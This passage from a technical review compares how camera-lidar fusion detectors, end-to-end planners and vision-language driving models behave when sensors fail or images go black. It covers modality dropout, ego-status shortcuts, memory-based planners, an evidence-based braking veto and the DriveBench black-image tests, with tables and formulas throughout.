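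MoME scored 71.2 with both sensors, 63.6 without cameras and 42.5 without lidar. The share of queries sent to each expert shows what affects the router's choices.

| Condition | Both sensors | Lidar expert | Camera expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Lidar lost | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Cameras lost | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar covers only 120 degrees | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the cameras | 81% | 15% | 4% |
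| Half of the objects return no lidar points | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |

With the lidar limited to 120 degrees, a third of the full circle, 38% of the queries still used both sensors. The router apparently identified the part of the scene that the lidar still covered, although it was trained only on complete failures. It uses only the features around each query, so a loss in one direction does not affect its choice in another.

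The router reacted much less when data was poor but present. In fog, it sent nearly every query to the expert that uses both sensors. When half of the objects returned no lidar points, its choices hardly changed, probably because the surrounding road still produced normal lidar features. The router detects large gaps in the data but does not measure how reliable the remaining data is.

Park and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, running all three experts and keeping the result with the highest confidence. With both sensors working, this scored only 33.4. The experts had been trained separately, so a confidence of 0.8 from one did not mean the same as 0.8 from another. The same problem can affect a car that runs separate camera and lidar detectors and uses the result with the higher confidence.

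A related detector, MEFormer, uses one decoder for all three cases. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (the 2024 paper that introduced it) describes how each training example passes through the decoder three times:

$$Z_{LC}=f(Q,[X_L;X_C]),\qquad Z_L=f(Q,X_L),\qquad Z_C=f(Q,X_C)$$

*Q* is the set of queries, *X<sub>L</sub>* and *X<sub>C</sub>* are the lidar and camera features, and *f* is the shared decoder. Training reduces the error of all three outputs, so every example also trains the decoder to work with a sensor missing. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, MEFormer scored 41.0 without lidar, slightly ahead of MoME at 40.6. *SARFusion* (2026) combines the local evidence for each query with an estimate of how reliable each sensor is across the whole scene, which might address the weakness in fog.

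### Weighting the sensors at each place

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, adjust the balance between sensors separately for every grid cell. Their network predicts a gate *g* from signals such as the density of lidar points, the distance from the car and the agreement between camera views. It also predicts a variance σ² for each sensor, which is high where the features seem uncertain. The fused feature is

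$$Q_{\text{fused}}=\frac{g\,Q_C/\sigma_C^2+(1-g)\,Q_L/\sigma_L^2}{g/\sigma_C^2+(1-g)/\sigma_L^2+\varepsilon}$$

where *Q<sub>C</sub>* and *Q<sub>L</sub>* are the camera and lidar features and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose *g* is 0.5, the camera variance is 4 and the lidar variance is 1. The camera then gets 20% of the weight. If the lidar fails and the network raises the lidar variance to 100, the camera's share rises to 96%. If the network leaves the variance at 1, the blank lidar features keep 80% of the weight. The formula protects the detector only if training has taught the network to recognise the failure.

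MambaFusion trains with a dropout probability of 0.15. It scores 74.9 with both sensors, about 63.8 without cameras (85.2% of the full score) and about 50.4 without lidar (67.3%). Its score without lidar is the highest among the detectors here, though part of it may come from the detector's memory, since it processes sequences of eight frames.

Zhang and colleagues' Grace-BEV combines a router with a gate, and adds both to an existing BEVFusion detector. Two experts build a camera BEV map from the same images. Expert A uses lidar geometry to place the image features, while Expert B works from the images alone. The router summarises the lidar map *F<sub>L</sub>* by its average and maximum values and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

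$$\alpha=\text{sigmoid}\bigl(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1\,[\text{avg}(F_L),\,\text{max}(F_L)])\bigr)$$

$$F_{\text{img}}=\alpha\,F_A+(1-\alpha)\,F_B$$

*W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The gate then examines the lidar map and the mixed camera map together and multiplies every value by a number between 0 and 1:

$$G=\text{sigmoid}\bigl(h(F_L\oplus F_{\text{img}})\bigr),\qquad F_{\text{fused}}=\text{Align}\bigl(G\odot(F_L\oplus F_{\text{img}})\bigr)$$

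Here *h* is a small convolutional network, and Align converts the result to the size the output network expects. Training has three phases. The first trains Expert B on cameras alone. The second trains the router and gate with dropout while the experts stay fixed, and the third fine-tunes the whole network with the same dropout.

| BEVFusion-MIT with modality dropout | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
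|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Gate | 67.5 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| Router and two experts | 67.2 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
| Router, two experts and gate | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The router and its lidar-independent expert account for most of the recovery without lidar, but they only work with careful training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the complete design in a single phase, it scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar. The additions require only 1.2 million extra parameters and about 0.05 milliseconds more computing time per frame.

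The value of α is a poor indicator of sensor health. It averaged 0.81 with both sensors and 0.49 with no lidar, so the lidar-guided expert kept about half of the weight in the camera map even when the lidar was missing. This did no harm to detection, since the learned mixture scored slightly higher than Expert B alone (32.8 against 31.6). But a monitoring program that treated α as the probability that the lidar works would report about a 50% chance during a complete lidar failure. Zhang and colleagues caution that α is not a calibrated estimate of reliability.

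*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a module with 3.3 million parameters after the fusion step of an existing detector, for systems that are hard to redesign. The module improved mAP by 1.2% when cameras dropped out, much less than retraining the whole detector with dropout can. *LiteFusion* (2025) starts from a camera-based detector and uses lidar as an aid.

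### What a fallback can recover

None of these methods can replace the measurements a lost sensor would have supplied, so their natural limit is the score of a similar detector trained on the remaining sensor alone.

| Detector | Trained on cameras alone | Fusion model, lidar lost | Trained on lidar alone | Fusion model, cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV (on BEVFusion-MIT) | 32.6 | 32.8 | Not reported | 63.6 |
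| CMT | 40.6 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| UniBEV | 36.9 | 35.0 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| MetaBEV | 49.4 | 39.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |

Without lidar, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, almost the same as its camera-only detector (32.6), so further gains would need a better camera branch. CMT and UniBEV score within about 2 points of their camera-only detectors. MetaBEV scores 10 points below its own, which suggests that its shared network still loses some camera performance. Without cameras, the three detectors that have a lidar-only version for comparison all score within 1 point of it.

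A recovered score of 30 to 40 is much better than zero, but the boxes are also less accurate than with both sensors. On the nuScenes test set, Yan and colleagues measured an average position error of 0.62 metres for a camera-only CMT and 0.28 metres for CMT with both sensors. The average speed error was 0.90 m/s instead of 0.26 m/s. A planner that keeps the same safety margins after a lidar failure would rely on precision the detector no longer has. The software should therefore inform the planner that the boxes now come from cameras alone, even if the list of objects looks normal.

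### For maps, the cameras matter more

Lidar matters more than cameras for detecting objects, but many fusion models also label each part of the BEV grid as drivable road, pedestrian crossing, lane divider or another map class, and losing the cameras can do more damage to this task. When Ge and colleagues tested BEVFusion on it, mean intersection over union fell from 62.7% with both sensors to 36.7% without lidar and 4.1% without cameras. Paint on the road is easy to see in an image but barely changes the shape that lidar measures.

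A BEVFusion model trained on lidar alone reached 48.6%, so the lidar data contained at least some of the information needed for the map, but the fused model had learned to rely on the cameras for it. With modality dropout, MetaBEV reached 53.7% without cameras and 54.4% without lidar, while its score with both sensors fell from 70.4% to 68.5%. Longer training raised these scores to 58.3% without cameras, 63.4% without lidar and 69.2% with both.

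A car using BEVFusion could therefore lose its cameras and still detect most vehicles while its lane map became useless. A test that measures only object detection would overstate how well the car works without cameras.

### Partial loss

Most real faults remove only part of a sensor's data. Kumar and colleagues tested an unmodified BEVFusion with the kind of simulated dirt used in the Simple-BEV test. Its score fell only from 68.5 to 65.7, because the lidar still located the objects. A camera-only version fell from 35.6 to 20.9 under the same dirt.

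They also removed lidar points at random, to imitate fog or heavy rain, while the cameras stayed clean.

| Lidar points removed | mAP, lidar alone | mAP, lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The cameras add 4 points to BEVFusion's score when the lidar is intact and 16 when the lidar has lost 90% of its data. The model can evidently use its images well as long as sparse lidar points cover the whole scene. When the last lidar points disappear, the score drops to about zero. A steady decline under partial loss therefore doesn't predict the collapse at total loss, and a test that stopped at 90% would have missed it.

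The location of the missing lidar points matters as much as their number. When Zhang and colleagues limited the lidar to 120 degrees, BEVFusion-MIT scored 20.2, or 30% of its normal score. The lidar still covered a third of the circle, so this result suggests that the detector found very little in the other two thirds, even though the cameras there were working. In Kumar and colleagues' test, BEVFusion kept 93% of its score after losing 60% of its lidar points at random.

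A blocked or broken lidar is more likely to lose a whole sector than to lose points evenly across its field of view. In the same 120-degree test, Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion-MIT's score from 20.2 to 41.1, and MoME reached 48.6. Removing a sector is therefore a harder test of whether the cameras can take over than removing points at random, and engineers can run it separately for each direction around the car.

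## End-to-end planners that keep driving without images

Some end-to-end planners keep producing smooth, plausible paths after every camera has gone black. They can do this because they also receive the car's ego status, and a path that continues the current speed and direction is right most of the time. The failure therefore can't be detected from the path alone, whereas a fusion detector that loses its lidar produces a visibly worse list of objects.

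### How ego status reaches the planner

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced ego status through two widely used planners, UniAD and VAD. Both build a BEV grid from the camera images, use it to detect objects and map the road, and then plan the next three seconds of driving. Ego status can enter at two points:

- **In the planner.** The software appends the car's speed, acceleration and other motion data to the query that produces the path.
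- **In the BEV grid.** Both planners build the grid with BEVFormer, which adds ego status to its grid queries before they sample any image features.

The second route is easy to overlook because removing it lowers BEVFormer's detection mAP only from 41.6 to 41.3. It affects the planned path much more. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's.

| Where ego status enters | UniAD | VAD |
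|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.03 m | 1.25 m |
| BEV grid only | 0.66 m | 0.72 m |
| BEV grid and planner | 0.46 m | 0.37 m |

Models that reuse earlier frames often use the car's own motion to align them. A planner may therefore receive some ego-status information even without an explicit input for it.

### Why imitation training rewards the shortcut

Imitation training reduces the distance between the planned path and the recorded human path, and over a few seconds the car's current motion predicts most of that path. On a straight road, the distance travelled after time *t* is

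$$s(t)=v\,t+\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

where *v* is the current speed and *a* the current acceleration. At a steady 50 km/h, the formula puts the car 41.7 metres ahead after three seconds. If the human driver kept going at that speed, the formula matches the recording without any image.

Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as driving straight ahead. A rule that continues straight at the current speed had an average path error of 0.83 metres, lower than VAD's without ego status. They also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. Its path error was 0.35 metres and its collision rate 0.37%, compared with 0.37 metres and 0.33% for VAD with six cameras and ego status.

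Once a network has learned this shortcut, the images can reduce the remaining training error only a little. The team compared versions of a simple planner with and without ego status, and the one with ego status reached a low training error much sooner. Its BEV features were strongest close to the car and often behind it, while those of the version without ego status were strongest ahead of the car.

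Ego status in a recording also reflects what the human driver saw, so a test on recordings can hide a planner's failure to react without images. If the driver has noticed the delivery van 40 metres ahead and is already braking at 2.7 m/s², the formula puts the car at 29.5 metres after three seconds, short of the van. A planner could therefore match the driver's braking without an image of the van. If the planner itself is driving when the front camera fails, nobody has reacted to the van, so the ego status shows a steady 50 km/h and the same formula puts the car at 41.7 metres, far enough to hit the van.

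### VAD with blank images

Li and colleagues gave the published VAD model blank images in place of all six camera views and left its ego status unchanged. In separate tests, they kept the images and changed the speed input.

| Input to VAD | Path error | Collision rate | Paths crossing a road boundary | Detection (NDS) | Map (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
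| Simulated rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 | 13.0 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 | 47.0 |

With blank images, VAD's detection and map scores fell to zero, but its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed input raised the path error to 3.19 metres, even though the cameras still worked. With a speed input of zero, the error was 6.16 metres, roughly the average distance the human drivers covered, because VAD planned to stay almost where it was. Since halving the input produced about half that error, the length of the planned path is evidently almost proportional to the speed input.

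The blind planner was less safe even though its path error rose only slightly. Over the full three seconds, the share of planned paths that hit another road user rose from 0.67% to 1.21%, or from about 34 to about 62 of the 5,119 usable test samples. The increase is small because few samples require a reaction to something on the road. Rain slightly lowered the collision rate, which further suggests that this rate is a poor measure of how well the planner uses its images.

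Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, found a similar problem when they removed individual objects instead of images. Their method removes one object query at a time from a trained planner and measures how far the path moves:

$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert_2$$

Here *Q* is the set of queries, *e* is the ego status and *f*<sub>∖i</sub> is the planner without query *i*. In SparseDrive, objects that could physically affect the car changed the planned path 9.5 times as much as objects that could not. In some frames, however, an irrelevant object changed it as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so these measures reveal little about which objects a planner relies on.

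Engineers could use the same comparison for cameras by running a planner twice on each scene, once with the real images and once with blank ones, and measuring how far the planned path moves. If the path hardly changes in scenes that require braking, the planner isn't using the camera images when they are needed.

### VAD and BridgeAD without ego status

Li and colleagues repeated the blank-image test on a version of VAD that receives no ego status. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) also left ego status out of BridgeAD, the planner they present in *Bridging Past and Future*, in response to the finding that planners relied on it too heavily.

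| Planner | Ego status as input | Path error, normal | Path error, blank images | Collision rate, normal | Collision rate, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.46 m | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 4.33 m | 1.09% | 7.63% |
| BridgeAD | No | 0.59 m | 2.76 m | 0.09% | 1.83% |

The collision rates of VAD and BridgeAD are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues and the BridgeAD team both also tested the official VAD model with ego status in the BEV grid only. Both report a path error of 0.72 metres, but the collision rate was 0.54% in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.21% in the BridgeAD team's.

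The two versions of VAD provide the best evidence that ego status hides the loss of the cameras, because they differ only in whether they use ego status. Without images or ego status, VAD receives only the navigation command. It can plan a typical path for "straight" or "turn left", but it has no measurement of the car's speed.

With blank images, the share of paths that crossed a road boundary stayed at 3.8% overall, even though it rose from 9.1% to 17.6% on turns. The average didn't change because the share fell from 3.1% to 1.7% on straight sections, which made up 87% of the samples. The blind planner crossed fewer boundaries there because it drove straight ahead conservatively.

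The lack of ego status probably also explains most of the increase in BridgeAD's error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, but it does not explain why the error stayed well below VAD's 4.33 metres. One possible reason is that BridgeAD's earlier plans supply some information about speed. BridgeAD plans six steps, half a second apart, and gives each step its own query. It stores the planning queries of the last three frames and combines each new query with the older ones for the same moment. The alignment of earlier frames might also supply some information about speed. The two planners also differ in their perception networks and training.

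If BridgeAD's memory does carry speed information, the planned path might look normal for about 1.5 seconds after the images fail during a drive, then deteriorate. That is the time covered by three stored frames at two frames per second. Traces of older plans could persist longer because each new query draws on previous ones. Testing this would require blanking the images halfway through a drive, once with the memory intact and once with it emptied.

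With only the front camera, BridgeAD's path error rose to 0.68 metres and its collision rate to 0.22%, so the front view supplies most of what the planner needs on nuScenes. Losing only the front camera would probably be more harmful than losing the other five, but the BridgeAD team did not test that case.

Leaving out ego status makes a camera failure easier to notice but does not make the car safer. With blank images, VAD's collision rate was 7.63% without ego status and 0.54% with it. A planner also needs the car's speed to determine when to brake. Guo and colleagues describe a compromise in two other planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, which sometimes mask the ego state during training. This resembles modality dropout applied to ego status.

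### Replacing the cameras with memories of a place

Later benchmarks contain fewer trivial scenes than nuScenes. On NAVSIMv1, a car that keeps its velocity constant scores only 20.7 out of 100. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) examined whether a planner must react to current traffic to score well on these benchmarks.

They used DrivoR, which turns the camera images into 64 tokens. One part of the planner combines the tokens with ego status to propose 64 paths, and another part scores the paths and selects the best. The team compared three versions:

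- **With cameras.** For NAVSIMv1 they used the published DrivoR model. For Bench2Drive they trained their own implementation for 20 epochs, meaning 20 passes through the training data.
- **Without cameras.** The software skips the layers that read the image tokens, which leaves only ego status. The team describes no retraining for this version.
- **With memories.** The software looks up tokens that the image network computed on earlier drives within 20 metres of the car's position. It uses up to ten memories and at most one from each drive. The team trained a new module to compress them and fine-tuned the planner on the result, for 5 epochs on NAVSIM and 20 on Bench2Drive.

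The memories contain roads, crossings and hints about how busy a place usually is, but nothing about the traffic in the test scene.

| Test | Cameras | No cameras | Memories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 score | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIMv2 score | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, extra road users inserted | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
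| Bench2Drive success rate | 30.5% | 2.4% | 9.5% |

On NAVSIMv1, memories recovered almost all of the score that DrivoR lost without cameras. It scored 89.8 with a single memory and 86.6 with a detailed map instead. In this benchmark, the planner outputs one four-second path, and the other vehicles then follow their recorded routes. When the memory version stopped at a red light or a crossing, the recorded car's ego status usually showed that it had already begun to brake. The memory version also drove more slowly where traffic was likely to be dense, which avoided many conflicts within the four seconds.

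Bench2Drive is harder to pass this way. It runs 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. Every route starts with the car at a standstill, so the initial ego status contains no information about what a human driver did. On routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, the driving score fell from 64.5 with cameras to 28.2 with memories. The memory version hit more pedestrians, ran more red lights and crashed more often when another vehicle cut in or braked hard. But it completed all five routes of one type, in which a car merges onto a highway, because slowing down before the merge was always enough.

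In the RealEngine tests where the simulator inserted extra road users, the memory version scored 28.1, below the 39.2 of the version with neither cameras nor memories. There were only 21 such tests, so the gap is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the memory version made more progress along roads it recognised and met more of the inserted vehicles, which its memories could not include.

### How far these tests apply to a sudden camera failure

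Löwens and colleagues show that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without reacting to current traffic. They limit their claim to benchmarks, and their results do not show that a car could continue safely after losing its cameras.

To drive without cameras, the memory version was given extra training, a store of earlier drives and its exact position. A planner that normally uses cameras has none of these when they fail. Even with this preparation, position errors typical of consumer equipment lowered the memory version's NAVSIMv1 score from 91.1 to 86.9.

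The version without cameras is closer to a sudden failure, but it skips the image tokens, which on a car requires software that has already recognised the failure. If black frames keep arriving, their residual features still enter the planner, and the result could be better or worse than 72.9.

On Bench2Drive, this version at first scored only 0.5 because it often stayed where it was. The team then made it select paths by progress alone, which raised the score to 11.6. Every route began at a standstill, so staying put may reflect the same tendency to continue the current motion that keeps a moving car moving, rather than caution about the missing images. Cutting the cameras while the car is travelling at 50 km/h would be a useful test.

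### Closed-loop tests with damaged sensors

A planner with low open-loop error can still fail to react to danger, even when all its cameras work. The BridgeAD paper reports tests of several planners in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that recreates imminent crashes with realistic images. BridgeAD collided in 76.2% of the runs and VAD in 92.5%, although both had open-loop collision rates below 1%.

Small errors can also grow as the model drives. If damaged images make a planner steer one degree per second too far to the left at 30 km/h, and nothing corrects the error, the car is 1.8 metres off course after five seconds. A planner with working cameras can correct the drift because the images show it, but blank images don't provide that feedback.

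In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) compared tests on recordings with live driving. They applied 41 kinds of camera damage and 31 kinds of lidar damage to the recordings, then injected such damage into the live sensor feeds of a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street without lane markings. The camera system was a small end-to-end network that turned each image into a steering command. The lidar system used separate programs for detection and planning.

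Some camera damage that looked mild on recordings still caused the car to leave its lane or collide, because a low average steering error can hide large individual errors. Other damage strongly affected the offline scores but had little visible effect on the road. Lidar damage mainly made the system detect fewer objects, but this too was a weak predictor of driving failures. The camera tests included darkening and cut-out patches but no dead feed, so they support closed-loop testing in general but do not measure what happens when a camera stops.

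### Reliability maps and an uncertainty output

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, built a planner that estimates which parts of its input are damaged. Their system, VG-SAF, receives a front camera image, a lidar scan and a navigation goal. During training, a program damages the images and scans in 13 ways, from mud to complete signal loss. It records the damage at each place as a number *M* between 0 (intact) and 1 (destroyed). The network learns to predict a variance *V* for each place, with the target

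$$\log V_{\text{target}}=\log V_{\text{clean}}+\alpha M$$

For most outputs α is 3, so the target variance of a destroyed area is *e*³, or about 20 times its normal value. The resulting reliability map controls how much of each feature reaches the planner:

$$A=t\,e^{-\eta V}$$

Here η is a learned positive number and *t* is the sensor's share of trust. The two sensors' shares add up to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15. If η is 0.2, an intact area with a variance of 1 keeps 82% of its feature strength before the trust share applies, while a destroyed area with a variance of 20 keeps 2%. The planner can therefore ignore a muddy patch and still use the rest of the image.

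The team tested VG-SAF on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with persistent sensor damage on every route. They compared it with TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar features through attention but doesn't measure how reliable those features are. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for infractions.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
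|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points over three runs. If TransFuser was not trained on the same damaged inputs, part of VG-SAF's lead may come from training on them rather than from the reliability maps.

VG-SAF is less suited to complete failures. When the camera signal disappeared, the predicted variance rose to 37.5 times normal, but the camera's share of trust fell by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the map can no longer pick out reliable areas when the whole signal is gone, and they recommend adding an external sensor-health signal or a fallback policy. Colour shifts raised the variance to only 1.1 times normal. A broken camera link can produce a green picture, which is a stronger colour change and was not among the training faults.

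VG-SAF also outputs one uncertainty value, *U*, for the whole path. For a path error *E*, averaged over the planned points, training minimises

$$\frac{E}{U}+2\log U$$

This expression is smallest when *U* equals *E*/2, so the output learns to predict the path's likely distance from the recorded one, not whether the planner has enough evidence. If engineers trained such an output on VAD's path errors, blank images would raise it by only about a quarter, because the average error rises from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. VG-SAF partly avoids this problem by also feeding each sensor's highest variance into the uncertainty output. Tao and colleagues suggest passing the uncertainty value to a safety controller, but their driving scores do not measure how often it would miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

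### Street images as a backup for a dirty lens

In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) supplemented the cameras with stored images of a place. Their module retrieves features of Google Street View photographs for 20 points along the next 100 metres of the route, and an existing planner combines them with its current sensor data. To simulate a dirty lens, the team laid real photographs of dirt, frost and fingerprints over the camera images in NAVSIMv2.

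| Condition of the lens | Planner alone | Planner with PriorEye |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Across the five kinds of dirt, the average drop shrank from 20.6% to 13.9%. Heavy mud still lowered the score of the planner with PriorEye by almost a third.

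The module can also handle photographs of the wrong place because it includes learned fallback tokens that do not depend on location. When the team replaced the photographs with ones from 500 metres away, the share of attention on these tokens rose from 29% to 97%. The score fell only to 45.3, compared with 38.5 for a version without the tokens.

This protection does not cover changes in traffic. Photographs of the correct street can show a hidden stop sign or crossing, but not a delivery van that stopped there a minute ago. If the front camera is heavily soiled, PriorEye may help the car stay in its lane, but the planner still has no evidence that the lane is clear.

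### A veto based on evidence

A path planned without images can look normal, so it will often pass checks on its shape. The planner's own uncertainty is not a sufficient check either, because it may reflect how predictable human driving usually is.

The safeguard for this confident error is an independent check that can veto a path when the evidence for it is missing. The check needs the health of each sensor from a source outside the planner, together with the record of observed areas that a camera-only detector also needs. It accepts a path only if the car could stop within the part of that path that a working sensor has recently observed to be clear:

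$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le s_{\text{obs}}$$

Here *t<sub>r</sub>* is the reaction time, *b* the available braking and *s*<sub>obs</sub> the length of clear, observed road ahead. Solving for speed gives the highest speed the check can accept:

$$v_{\max}=-b\,t_r+\sqrt{b^2t_r^2+2\,b\,s_{\text{obs}}}$$

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limits are as follows.

| Clear road observed ahead | Highest acceptable speed |
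|---|---|
| 40 m | 73 km/h |
| 20 m | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 33 km/h |
| 5 m | 22 km/h |

The check rejects any faster path, even if the planner has no internal representation of the van, because the rule depends on observed road rather than detected objects. The software also needs to reduce *s*<sub>obs</sub> as the last good image ages, because another road user may have entered the lane since then.

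The veto will sometimes stop a car whose path was clear. VAD's results with blank images suggest that most paths planned without images would be harmless on an ordinary road. The veto cannot identify the harmless ones without a view of the road, so it rejects them too.

A second working sensor can prevent some of these stops. If mud covers the camera, lidar can still confirm that the lane is free of vehicles, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. In the VG-SAF experiments, the planner that used only lidar often ran red lights. The check therefore has to require the right evidence for each manoeuvre. At a junction with signals, it should reject a path that depends on a green light no camera has observed. Stored photographs and memories of earlier drives, like reconstructed views, do not count as current observations.

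## Vision-language driving models that answer and plan without seeing

A vision-language driving model can also produce a normal-looking path without images. Besides ego status, it can use its text input and what it learned during pretraining about how streets and traffic usually look. Some of these models therefore describe scenes that no working camera shows.

### How images and text become an answer or a path

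An image network cuts each camera picture into patches and turns them into tokens, vectors in the same format as those that represent pieces of text. The language model reads the image tokens *V* and the text tokens *T* as one sequence and produces its output *y* one token at a time:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid V,T)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},V,T)$$

When the model answers a question, its output tokens are pieces of words. To plan a path, a VLA may output tokens that stand for small movements of the car, write the path as numbers, or pass its internal features to another network that computes the path. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the model can always pick one, even if every image is black.

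Suppose the model has to decide whether a car is going ahead, turning left or turning right. In simplified form, the model gives each answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. From the text alone, "going ahead" scores 1.1 and the other answers score 0, which makes "going ahead" 60% likely. A clear image of a car turning left adds 3 to the score for "turning left", making it 83% likely. If the image is black, those 3 points are missing, and the model answers "going ahead" as fluently as it would have answered "turning left".

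The text scores come from training, which rewards a preference for "going ahead" if most cars in the examples do so.

### DriveBench: answers to questions about black images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on RoboBEV, measured this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with their DriveBench benchmark. They selected 200 moments from DriveLM, a question-and-answer dataset about nuScenes scenes, and tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of image damage, and fully black images, which they call "text-only".

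Of the 20,498 questions, 1,261 concern perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. The other 19,237 mention or ask about the damage. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers from 0 to 100 for correctness and the quality of the explanation.

The table shows grades for multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving. In the Camera Crash setting, some cameras deliver black frames.

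| Model | Clean images | Camera Crash | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9 | 38.1 | 43.6 |
| InternVL2 (8B) | 46.6 | 45.3 | 52.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 42.6 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 38.2 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 22.4 | 22.0 | 12.5 |

GPT-4o and InternVL2 scored higher with black images than with clean ones. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored nearly as well with black images (73.2) as with clean ones (75.8). But four of the 12 models lost more than 70% of their score on the 61 prediction questions, so Xie and colleagues' conclusion that text-only scores closely match clean ones does not hold for every model. A lower score does not necessarily mean a model is more dangerous, since one that declined to answer would also score close to zero.

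Human participants answering questions about 15 sampled moments were 93% accurate with clean images and 80% accurate under Camera Crash, so the view they needed was probably still available in many cases. The text-only setting is therefore the better test of complete camera loss.

### How unbalanced answers hide the missing images

Accuracy on the same questions helps explain these scores. GPT-4o chose the right answer 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. "Going ahead" is correct for half of the questions, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 50% in every setting because it nearly always gave that answer. Even with clean images, GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than it would have by always answering "going ahead", so its accuracy had little room to fall when the images were black.

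The wording of the questions also contains clues. Each question names a camera and gives the object's coordinates in the image, and a car in the middle of the rear view is probably driving the same way as the test car. Xie and colleagues also tested the models without coordinates, marking the object with a red box in the image instead. Blacking out the image then removed the box too, and the smaller Qwen2-VL's accuracy on black images fell from 56.5% to 50.0%, the score for always answering "going ahead". Adding two earlier frames did not remove the problem, since the model still scored 51.5% when all the frames were black.

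Fine-tuning on driving questions can make a model more prone to answering without seeing. DriveLM-Agent was fine-tuned on the original DriveLM questions, which are much less balanced than those in DriveBench. Xie and colleagues tested it on such questions while removing its visual input in two ways.

| Input to DriveLM-Agent | Perception questions correct | Behaviour questions correct |
|---|---|---|
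| Clean images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| All visual features set to zero | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| All pixels set to zero | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| Random guessing | 27.6% | 23.4% |

With no visual features, the model still answered more than 90% of the perception questions correctly, about the same as always answering "going ahead". The behaviour questions are harder to guess because they ask about both the car's steering and its speed, although 78.6% of their answers include "going straight".

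On perception questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with zeroed pixels than with zeroed features. A black image still produces residual features, which apparently made the model less likely to give the most common answer. A test that zeroes the features would therefore overstate how well this model answers when its cameras deliver black frames.

The automatic grader can also reward invented answers. In one planning example, the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. With the clean image, the larger Qwen2-VL mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and advised stopping, which earned 43 points. With a black image, it wrote that the object was probably a pedestrian or a stationary object and advised slowing down or stopping, which was also wrong but earned 77 points.

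The tested models date from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5) and 2024 (GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and Phi-3.5), so their scores are not a reliable guide to how current models perform. Xie and colleagues also caution that they studied answers in words, and models that output a path may behave differently. Tests from 2026 examine such models directly.

### Asking the model whether its images are damaged

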